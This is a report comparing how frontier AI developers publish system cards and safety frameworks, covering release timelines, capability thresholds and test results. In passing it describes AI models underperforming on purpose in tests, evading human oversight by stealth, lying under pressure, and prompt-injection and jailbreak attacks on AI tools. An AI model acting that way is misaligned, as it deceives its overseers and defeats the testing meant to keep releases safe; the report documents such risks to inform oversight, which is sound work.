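# Pre-deployment testing and system cards: how frontier AI developers' records compare

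## System cards, capability tests and what developers promised

A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes what a model can do, how the developer tested it for dangers, what the tests found and which safeguards are in place. Some developers call it a model card or a safety report. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, usually publish one around the time they release a new model. The documents range from a few pages to well over a hundred.

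For most models, the system card is the main public account of what happened before release. Outsiders can test the finished product, but they can't see the earlier versions the company tested or the results it set aside. Many companies have also published a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Companies with a framework would be expected to test and report more reliably than those without one. Even if they do, the framework may not be the reason, because the companies that wrote frameworks first may already have been more careful.

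### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that accompanies a model and gives its intended uses, the data behind it, and its performance broken down by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type. They had narrow models in mind, such as a program that detects smiling faces in photographs. They proposed the card because a single accuracy figure can hide that such a program works badly for some groups of people, and because a buyer may use it in ways its makers never intended.

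A general-purpose chatbot has no short list of intended uses, and some of the harms its developer fears come from deliberate misuse. Much of the system card that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in March 2023 dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and whether the model could act on its own. A system card covers the filters and product built around the model as well as the model itself, but few writers distinguish it from a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) treat the terms as synonyms in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, and this report uses "system card" for both from here on.

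### A dangerous-capability test from start to finish

Dangerous-capability evaluations are the part of a system card that matters most for catastrophic risk. They test whether a model could give serious help with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, automate AI research, or escape human control.

A developer called Halden has trained a new model. Halden's policy requires stronger safeguards if a model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon. The level of a dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards is called a capability threshold.

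Halden can't test for this directly, because that would require building the weapon. It hires biologists, who judge that novices mostly fail in the lab, when an experiment goes wrong and they can't work out why. The biologists write 200 questions about troubleshooting experiments on harmless organisms. Professional virologists average 45 percent on them. Halden decides in advance that if the model scores under 30 percent, it will stop testing and assume that novices using the model would still face this obstacle.

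The version of the model that Halden plans to sell answers 44 of the 200 questions correctly, or 22 percent. It refuses to answer 90 of them, and Halden's scoring counts every refusal as a wrong answer. Of the 110 questions it does answer, it gets 40 percent right. Users often find ways around refusals, so Halden repeats the test on a helpful-only model, a version of the same model without its trained refusals. That version gets 84 right, or 42 percent.

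Halden's staff then turn to elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. They rewrite the instructions, let the model search the scientific literature, and have it answer each question ten times and keep the most common answer. The score rises to 116, or 58 percent, well above the virologists' score.

Question-based tests alone can no longer rule out that the model has reached the threshold, so Halden runs a trial with people. Sixty volunteers with no laboratory training attempt a harmless procedure that stands in for part of the real work. Six of the 30 who have only the internet succeed, compared with 15 of the 30 who also have the helpful-only model. The gap is 30 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 points to about 53. Statistics can't settle whether this is "significant help", so a committee at Halden makes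 the judgment. It decides that it can't rule out significant help and treats the threshold as reached. Under its policy, the company may release the model only after it adds a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, checks that the filter holds up against determined users, and tightens security around the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model), since a thief who had them could strip out the refusals.

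In its system card, Halden could report only the 22 percent score on a test of biology troubleshooting, or it could report the 58 percent, the virologists' 45 percent, the trial and the committee's reasons. Both cards would be accurate, but a reader of the first would believe roughly the opposite of what Halden knows.

Real developers follow much the same sequence. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes three kinds of assessment. The one that takes the fewest resources compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer judged safe. A "bottleneck" assessment tests for the particular skill that experts think keeps novices from causing serious harm, as Halden's questions did. In a threat simulation, people work through a large part of the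 dangerous task, with and without the model. The Forum also warns developers to check whether a low score reflects inability, since the model may have refused or may have underperformed on purpose (which researchers call "sandbagging").

### How a safety framework ties tests to releases

Halden's policy is a small-scale version of a safety framework. The core of a framework is a company's promise that if tests show a model has reached a certain capability, the company will have certain protections in place before it goes further, and will stop if it can't. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them.

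Not every framework has all the parts of that promise. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, and conditions for halting a release in a slightly different nine. Only seven included a commitment to elicit a model's full abilities during testing. Without that commitment, a company could follow its framework and still stop testing at Halden's 22 percent.

Companies also set different thresholds for the same risk. At the time of METR's comparison, Anthropic's first threshold for weapons concerned help to people "with basic technical backgrounds". OpenAI's equivalent for biology and chemistry also concerned novices, but OpenAI measured the help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measured the additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. Two companies could therefore run the same tests on the same model and correctly reach different verdicts, which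 is one reason readers can learn little from "below our threshold" in a system card on its own.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Low scores against such standards are perhaps to be expected in a field this young. Their more damaging finding is that most of the companies qualify their most important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", so an outsider often can't tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

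Companies also rewrite their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's between September 2023 and 2026. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It reports that Anthropic's February 2026 version turned several things the company had committed to do on its own, including considering a pause, into recommendations for the whole industry. The Institute judges that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges to pause. Having a framework therefore means a somewhat different commitment in 2026 than it did in 2024, even for the same company.

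### The two promises about publication

Before any law required it, the leading developers made two sets of voluntary promises relevant to system cards. In the first, on 21 July 2023, seven companies agreed to eight commitments at the White House. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

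The sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) comes closest to promising system cards. The companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report was to describe the company's safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". It was also to cover significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

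This wording has since caused trouble over scope and timing. The commitment covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether the frontier is fixed at July 2023, which would cover every flagship model today, or moves as models improve, which would let a company release a model slightly weaker than its rival's best without having to publish a report. Nolan and Kahn take the second reading. The companies also set themselves no deadline for the reports. Both problems arose in spring 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card.

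The second set of promises dates from the AI summit in Seoul. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024 and later added signatories. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text and the sixteen original names.

First, the signatories agreed to show how they were meeting their commitments by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Second, they affirmed existing good practices, one of which is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations", and appropriate and inappropriate uses. Third, in the seventh commitment, they undertook to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of the first six, which include assessing risks before deployment and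 setting thresholds. They may withhold information if publishing it would make harm more likely or give away commercial secrets, and the damage would outweigh the public's gain from knowing. Even then, they should show trusted actors, such as their home governments, what they keep from the public.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, sets this transparency clause beside the first commitment, under which companies assess risks across a model's whole life, including, "as appropriate, before and during training". Read together, the two clauses commit companies to openness about more than the final product, but not to publishing a system card for each model. A company could publish a general account of how it assesses risk and argue that it had complied.

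The two promises overlap less than press accounts tend to suggest. The White House commitment covers reports on individual releases but not a framework. At Seoul, companies made a firm promise on the framework, while reporting on individual models was only listed as a good practice. xAI and the French company Mistral signed at Seoul but were not among the seven companies in the White House commitment, so their duty to publish safety test results was weaker from the start.

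The Seoul signatories' definition of frontier AI is wider in one respect, because it covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", including those that only equal the best. A developer whose models are less capable than the leaders' can still say that it has never built a frontier model.

Neither set of promises had any means of enforcement. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice have since turned parts of them into legal or quasi-legal duties.

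### Who counts as an adopter

Comparing companies with and without a framework requires a rule for telling them apart. There are at least three options: a company could count as an adopter if it signed at Seoul, if it has published a framework, or if it follows its framework in practice.

The third is the most important to know and the hardest to establish. Some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic, for instance, reported in a Future of Life Institute survey that most of the policies and safeguards in its framework were fully in operation. Outsiders would struggle to check that answer, given the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues describe. The comparison would also be circular if following a framework includes publishing test results, because companies that follow theirs would then publish more by definition.

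A Seoul signature is easy to verify but is limited evidence of what a company went on to do, because several signatories never published the safety framework they had promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, are borderline cases. The other twelve of the twenty signatories (the original sixteen and four that joined later) published frameworks. Every company with a framework had signed, so the twelve cannot be compared with a non-signatory that has one. Seoul did not prompt all twelve frameworks, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one before the summit.

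That leaves publication as the workable test, so an adopter here means a developer that has published its own safety framework. A signatory is any developer that signed at Seoul, regardless of what it did afterwards. The table classifies the main developers this way. Its White House column covers the seven companies that made commitments in July 2023. The framework entries are based on the Future of Life Institute's evidence up to 3 June 2026, except those for Amazon and Microsoft, which are based on METR's comparison of December 2025.

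| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Published framework | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Responsible Scaling Policy | Adopter |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Preparedness Framework | Adopter |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Frontier Safety Framework | Adopter |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Adopter |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Adopter |
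| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Frontier Governance Framework | Adopter |
| xAI | No | Yes | Risk Management Framework | Adopter |
| Mistral | No | Yes | None | Signatory, non-adopter |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No | Yes | None | Signatory, non-adopter |
| DeepSeek | No | No | None | Non-adopter |
| Alibaba | No | No | None | Non-adopter |

Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, are both on the original list of sixteen Seoul signatories. The Institute found no published framework from either company more than a year after the deadline they had accepted. Mistral has also signed the EU Code of Practice, whose signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, so it may well have a document that the public can't read. That document would have some value to a regulator, but it wouldn't make Mistral an adopter in the sense used here, because the category is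 meant for companies that outsiders can hold to their frameworks.

In 2024, Mistral could arguably say that the Seoul promise did not apply to it because its models were behind the frontier. That argument has been harder to make since 6 October 2026, when Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, and described it under the heading "Frontier performance", although it mainly compared the model with other open-weight models (models that anyone can download).

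DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign at Seoul, but they and Z.ai have signed a set of Chinese commitments from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Signatories agree, among other things, to assess how people might abuse AI systems in frontier fields. The Future of Life Institute doesn't treat the commitments as a framework, because they are a shared text and none of the three companies has published a policy of its own. That seems right, though calling the companies "non-adopters" can wrongly suggest that they have promised nothing.

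The twelve adopters of December 2025 also differ from one another. METR notes that two of them, Cohere and Nvidia, focus more on risks in particular domains than on catastrophe, and neither framework contains capability thresholds of the kind Halden used. If the definition required thresholds, only nine of the twelve would count as adopters.

### Four practices that outsiders can observe

Much of what matters about testing isn't public. For example, outsiders can't tell how hard a company's staff tried to elicit a model's abilities unless the company describes the effort. Four practices do leave public evidence, which can be used to compare developers that have frameworks with developers that don't.

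The most basic point of comparison is whether a system card exists for a given model. The answer can be unclear when a developer releases a preview first, or presents a new model as a minor update that an older card already covers.

The next measure is the documentation lag, the number of days between a model's first public availability and the publication of its card. If the card comes out a month after the model, people use the model for a month before they can read the card's account of its risks. The lag doesn't include internal deployment, when a company's own staff use a model, often before the public can.

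Coverage is harder to score because a card may have a long section on fairness and nothing on biological weapons, or a developer may report testing for cyberattack skills but give no result. A useful comparison records which of the main dangers each developer tested for, what numbers it gave, and whether it described the model version tested and how testers elicited its capabilities.

Finally, external testing is testing by people outside the company, such as a government institute or an independent evaluator like METR. At the White House, the seven companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming", in which staff and outsiders attack the model to find flaws. The Seoul signatories affirmed the same practice for severe and novel threats, but their commitment to public disclosure is looser. They agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing risks. A company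 that used no outsiders could satisfy that clause by saying so, though it would still fall short on the red-teaming itself.

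## The release records of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they have had the most time to make following them routine. If a framework makes a company report its tests reliably, the effect should be visible in these three companies' records. They usually publish a system card on the day they release a major model. The main exceptions came within about ten weeks in early 2025, when OpenAI and Google already had frameworks in force.

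The table lists main releases since February 2025. A model counts as public from the first day customers could use it, even if the developer called the release a preview or an experiment.

| Developer | Release | Public from | First card | Lag (days) | Dangerous-capability results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 0 | Yes |
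| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | n/a | No |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 | Yes |
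| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 5 February 2025 | None listed | n/a | Only as comparisons in a later card |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | Not at first; by 9 May 2025 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 | Yes, in a separate report |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 24 February 2025 | 0 | Yes |
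| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 (addendum) | 0 | Yes, from a shorter set of tests |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 | Yes |

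Some gaps in the table are more serious than others. OpenAI published its results for deep research three weeks after subscribers began using the tool. It never published a card for GPT-4.1, so outsiders still can't check how the model would have scored on tests for weapons or cyberattacks. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came late and also lacked results from such tests, an omission that a count of published cards would not reveal.

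### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and promoted it as its most capable so far. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release, including with "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson didn't answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested it. Besides the White House and Seoul promises, the reporters cited a G7 code of conduct from October 2023, under which Google had agreed to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of its advanced systems.

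Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated 16 April, was six pages long and didn't mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager", as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. He thought Google might not have finished its safety testing, or might have a new policy of withholding results until it released a model to all users. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had gone back on its commitments, and promised a fuller technical report once the final version was out.

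A longer version of the card helps somewhat in choosing between Bankston's explanations. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, has 17 pages and covers tests for weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and "deceptive alignment", which here means the ability to get around human oversight by stealth. Google corrected one of the charts in this update, so at least some of the results had appeared in an earlier version. All of these results were public by 9 May at the latest, 45 days after the release.

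Google found that the model reached none of its "critical capability levels", the company's name for capability thresholds. It did reach an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google sets alert thresholds well below the critical levels to give early warning. Halden, the imaginary developer, might set its critical level at a score of 60 percent and its alert threshold at 40. If a model scored 35, Halden would assume that no model it built before the next round of tests could gain the 25 points needed to reach the critical level, so it would not run the full tests on each one. If a model scored 45, Halden would start testing more often and prepare its safeguards. The method assumes that capabilities grow without sudden jumps, which Google calls "approximate continuity".

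This matters for Google's claim that it had tested the model. Google wrote that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that 2.5 would probably stay below the critical levels, and that it tests "at a regular cadence and on exceptional capability jumps". On that reading of its framework, Google could release a new flagship first and finish the dangerous-capability tests afterwards. The spokesperson's statement of 2 April fits that order. The card separates development and assurance evaluations, which largely cover topics such as hate speech and child safety, from the framework tests. The spokesperson didn't claim that the list was complete. Still, Google may have been truthful about testing before release without having finished the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk.

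Google's safety margin held, since the model passed the alert level for cyber capabilities but not the critical level. The company then did roughly what its framework prescribes. When it released an updated version on 6 May, it repeated some of the cyber tests, and the new version solved 22 of 48 challenges on the broadest benchmark, compared with 21 for the March version. For the other dangers, where the March version had set off no alert, Google relied on the earlier results. But for several weeks the public was using a model capable of setting off Google's cyber alert, and nobody outside the company could have known that from the model's card.

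The dispute returned in August, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to name the outside bodies that test its models. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5.

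The lawmakers' complaint about a "minimal" card was partly out of date by then, because Google had published the May version and, in June, a longer report. Their complaint about outside testing was better founded. In the May card, Google mentions external testers for weapons risks but doesn't name them, and it reports only its own results.

Whether Google broke its White House commitment depends on how literally one reads it. The commitment had no deadline, and by 9 May Google had published much of what it had promised. But the lawmakers' reading seems closer to the commitment's purpose, since a report that arrives six weeks late is little help to people already using the model.

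### Deep research

OpenAI's late system card came earlier in the year and drew less attention. On 2 February 2025 the company launched deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web for up to half an hour and then writes a report. It ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. At first, only subscribers to Pro, the most expensive individual plan, could use it.

A day later, OpenAI added a note to *Introducing deep research* (2025) saying that it had tested the underlying model and rated it "Medium" risk. It said it would publish a system card "when we widen access to Plus users", meaning subscribers to a cheaper plan. OpenAI widened access and published the card, with its evidence for the rating, on 25 February, three weeks after adding the note.

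OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) rates the tool Medium in all four categories the company then tracked: weapons, cybersecurity, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI's framework then allowed a model to be released. OpenAI also described how an outside tester had used deep research to find the social media channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. Other tests covered prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions on a web page to hijack a tool that reads it. The most successful attack, which involved images, worked 18.5 percent of the time before OpenAI added protections and 2.6 percent afterwards.

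OpenAI says it completed rigorous testing before the Pro launch, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. It also wrote that, before widening access, it took time for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks", so Pro subscribers were already using the tool during some of the testing.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 through its API, the interface that other companies use to build products on its models. In *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, OpenAI called it "a leading model for coding" and claimed that it beat GPT-4o "across the board". The company published no system card and told reporters that it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, did better on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan noted that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o and placed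 its risks below the level that would block a release, but nobody outside the company could tell whether a more capable successor was still below that level.

CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* gives OpenAI's reasoning more fully. A spokesperson pointed to two passages. The first, from a revised Preparedness Framework that OpenAI had published the same week as the model, applies to any deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks the company's existing safeguards report doesn't address. The second, from a 2023 OpenAI post, repeats that the White House commitment applies only to frontier models.

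Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepted that people could reasonably disagree about whether fine-tuned models need this testing. But he thought OpenAI had backed away from an earlier commitment to test them and should have been clearer about it.

SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, also compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o, using a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules and more than 1,000 simulated cases. It found GPT-4.1 three times as likely to wander off topic and allow misuse. However, its researchers had written the chatbot's instructions for GPT-4o, and they got better results after spending four or five hours on new ones. The finding matters to a business that switches from one model to the other and keeps its old instructions, though it has no bearing on weapons or escape from human control. A system card would have been a natural place to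 warn about the problem.

On 14 May, 30 days after the API release, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT users and made the smaller GPT-4.1 mini the fallback for free users who had reached their GPT-4o limit. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* refer readers to the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page it had just launched, for detailed results. VentureBeat reported results from the hub in which GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 out of 1 on standard tests of whether it avoids unsafe answers and 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic set of attacks designed to get past a model's refusals.

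Those figures are useful, and the last is rather unflattering, so the hub was more than public relations. But they measure how well the model refuses and how accurate it is, not what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. OpenAI also didn't present the hub as a substitute for a system card, which GPT-4.1 didn't have. In a passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, OpenAI wrote on the hub that "system cards describe safety metrics at launch", whereas the hub lets it share them on an ongoing basis.

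### When a preview counts as a release

Google and OpenAI both treated early access as less than a full release, and there are reasons to do so. A preview may soon be replaced, as the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was within six weeks, and a card about it would then need revising. OpenAI limited deep research to 100 queries a month per subscriber and wanted to see how people used it before expanding access. Early access helps developers catch problems while a system has fewer users, and a rule that discouraged it could make releases less safe.

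Neither company chose who could use its model. Anyone in a supported country who paid for OpenAI's Pro plan could use deep research. Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro through its public AI Studio site and, by mid-April, was making it widely available to American college students. In a trial with a few dozen partners under contract, the developer knows who the users are and can cut them off. When anyone can sign up, so can people who mean harm, even if the model is labelled experimental. The British lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point at which a model becomes publicly accessible, and that definition seems right.

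OpenAI and Google have both published cards for unfinished models. OpenAI (2025) describes GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" in the card it published on the day of the model's release, two days after the late card for deep research. Google titled its document *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* and then amended it for the second preview.

Google's critics largely overlooked another consequence of the preview defence. If a card is due only when a model stops being experimental, a company can let the public use a model and then retire it without ever having to publish a card. According to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only", and the list has no card for it. The omission also affected the next release. Google justified its confidence in Gemini 2.5 by its tests of the 2.0 generation, and it published the comparison with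 2.0 Pro only in the later card for 2.5.

### Who decides what is frontier

Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model depends on the comparison. In OpenAI's launch post, it scored 54.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. This was higher than any other OpenAI model in the comparison, including the reasoning models o3-mini (49.3) and o1 (41.0). On problems from a mathematics competition, GPT-4.1 scored 48.1 percent, compared with 87.3 for o3-mini.

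Two days later OpenAI released o3. Google's May card lists software test scores of 69.1 percent for o3, 70.3 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 63.8 percent for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the companies used different set-ups. By this measure, GPT-4.1 was OpenAI's best public model at fixing software for two days but was never the best in the industry. If the White House commitment covers only models more powerful than the current frontier, OpenAI probably complied with it.

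OpenAI could also have given reporters a better argument. Seven weeks earlier, it had published its evaluation of deep research, which ran on an early version of o3, a stronger reasoner than GPT-4.1. If the stronger model had stayed at Medium, the weaker one probably would have too. This isn't certain, because GPT-4.1 had strengths of its own, such as handling inputs of up to a million tokens (very roughly, several long novels). But the danger from the missing card was likely small.

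"Not frontier" is generally a poor reason to skip a system card, though, because a model can pass a capability threshold while trailing several others. GPT-6.2 Sol is cheaper and less capable than GPT-6.2 Astra, yet OpenAI rates both "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Sol's rating is lower only in AI self-improvement. If OpenAI published cards only for its best model, it would leave out Sol despite the "Critical" cybersecurity rating.

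The clause in OpenAI's framework about a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold is a much better criterion, because it concerns what the model can do rather than where it ranks. But OpenAI decides privately whether a model meets it. For GPT-4.1, the public got only a remark to journalists and a pointer to two policy documents. A page with the reasoning and a few test scores would have taken the company little work and given outsiders something specific to disagree with.

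### The record since mid-2025

For their main models, OpenAI and Google have not repeated the lapses of early 2025. GPT-5 in August, Gemini 3 Pro in November and GPT-5.2 in December all had cards on release day. These releases are the more telling ones, because California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model since January 2026. Same-day cards after that date are weaker evidence of what the companies would do by choice. (The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, concerns that law and not a missing card.)

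OpenAI has also changed how it handles smaller updates. In June 2025, two months after GPT-4.1, it released o3-pro without a separate card and referred users to the card for o3, since the two share an underlying model. This was more defensible than publishing nothing, but not entirely satisfying, because scores for o3 may understate what o3-pro can do. OpenAI designed o3-pro to think for longer, and its expert reviewers preferred it to o3 in every category they tested. Google published a separate card for Deep Think, its longer-thinking version of Gemini 2.5.

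By 2026 OpenAI was covering such releases with addenda. It published the GPT-5.2 card as an update to the GPT-5 card, on the grounds that its approach to safety was largely the same. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a 22 September entry for a new appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI published another card for those two when it updated them in October, and its *Deployment safety* page also lists an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. Under its April 2025 practice, OpenAI might have called several of these models "not frontier" and released them without a card. GPT-6.1 Astra is missing from the table because OpenAI withheld it.

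With GPT-6 Astra, unlike with deep research, most customers could read the system card before they could use the model. OpenAI published the card on the first day of access, which its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says began with "a limited set of organizations" and would reach paying ChatGPT users over the following days. This was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. By the company's definition, such a model can discover and exploit unknown security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems with little human direction. The card describes the safeguards OpenAI imposed on its own staff's use of the model.

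The change log lets readers check the record. They can see, for example, that OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published on the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, also has a change log, along with sections on biological, cyber and self-improvement tests.

Google's record is harder to reconstruct because Google DeepMind lists only one date for each card, generally that of the latest update. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that date is 27 June 2025, and treating it as the original publication date would give a lag of 94 days instead of 22. Still, the first version of a card can't be newer than the listed date. The cards for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro are dated the day Google released each model, so both must have been ready by then. For Gemini 4 Argon, the list shows that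 a card existed by 13 October 2026.

Google has also kept publishing cards for its specialised and cheaper models. Bankston worried in April 2025 that a report "once per model family" would mean no separate results for specialised versions. His fear hasn't come true as far as the existence of cards goes. Google has since published them for a version of Gemini 2.5 that operates a computer, several audio and image models, and each of its fast, cheaper Flash models from 3.5 to 3.8.

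With Gemini 3 Pro, Google moved the details of its dangerous-capability results from the model card to a separate Frontier Safety Framework report. This leaves more room to describe the tests, but it also means Google can publish a card on time while the more important report is late or missing. Google DeepMind's list doesn't include framework reports, so it doesn't show whether Gemini 3.5 Flash had one when its card appeared in May 2026. A single page listing every model's card, framework report and first-publication date would answer such questions.

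Anthropic has the best record of the three for publishing on time. Each of its releases in the table, which covers the company only to February 2026, had a card or an addendum on the day of release, with results from tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The closest case to an omission is Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, for which Anthropic ran a shorter set of tests. Its policy required the full set only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed, and the company judged that Opus 4.1 was not.

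OpenAI made much the same judgment about GPT-4.1, and in both cases the developer was free to decide what counted as a big enough step. But Anthropic published its reasoning and the results of the tests it ran on the day of release. None of the three companies' frameworks required this for a minor update, and in the spring of 2025 two of the companies had not reliably done so for major ones. xAI had no final framework when it released its flagship model, Grok 4, that July, and it did not publish a card for the model until about six weeks later.

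## xAI and Meta before and after publishing a framework

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already had frameworks when they made the releases described so far, so those releases can't show what the companies would have published without one. xAI and Meta each published a first framework in February 2025, so each company's releases before and after that date can be compared. This avoids some of the problems of comparing companies such as xAI and Anthropic, which differ in far more than their policies. Some problems remain, because much else changed at xAI and Meta over the same period.

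xAI went from publishing no system cards to publishing them for its main models. Two of those cards came six or seven weeks late, though, and in 2026 the company dropped the only numerical limits in its framework. Meta's reporting was thin just after it adopted a framework and improved about a year later.

The table lists xAI's main releases. MASK measures how often a model lies under pressure, so a lower figure is better. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of practical questions about laboratory work with viruses, and a higher score means a more capable and potentially more dangerous model.

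| Release | Public from | Card dated | Lag (days) | Dishonest answers on MASK | VCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | None | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 | 43% | 60%, later given as 55% |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 0 | 49% | 61% |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 | 49 | 27% (modified test) | 54% |
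| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 | 0.67% (new grading) | 65.5% |
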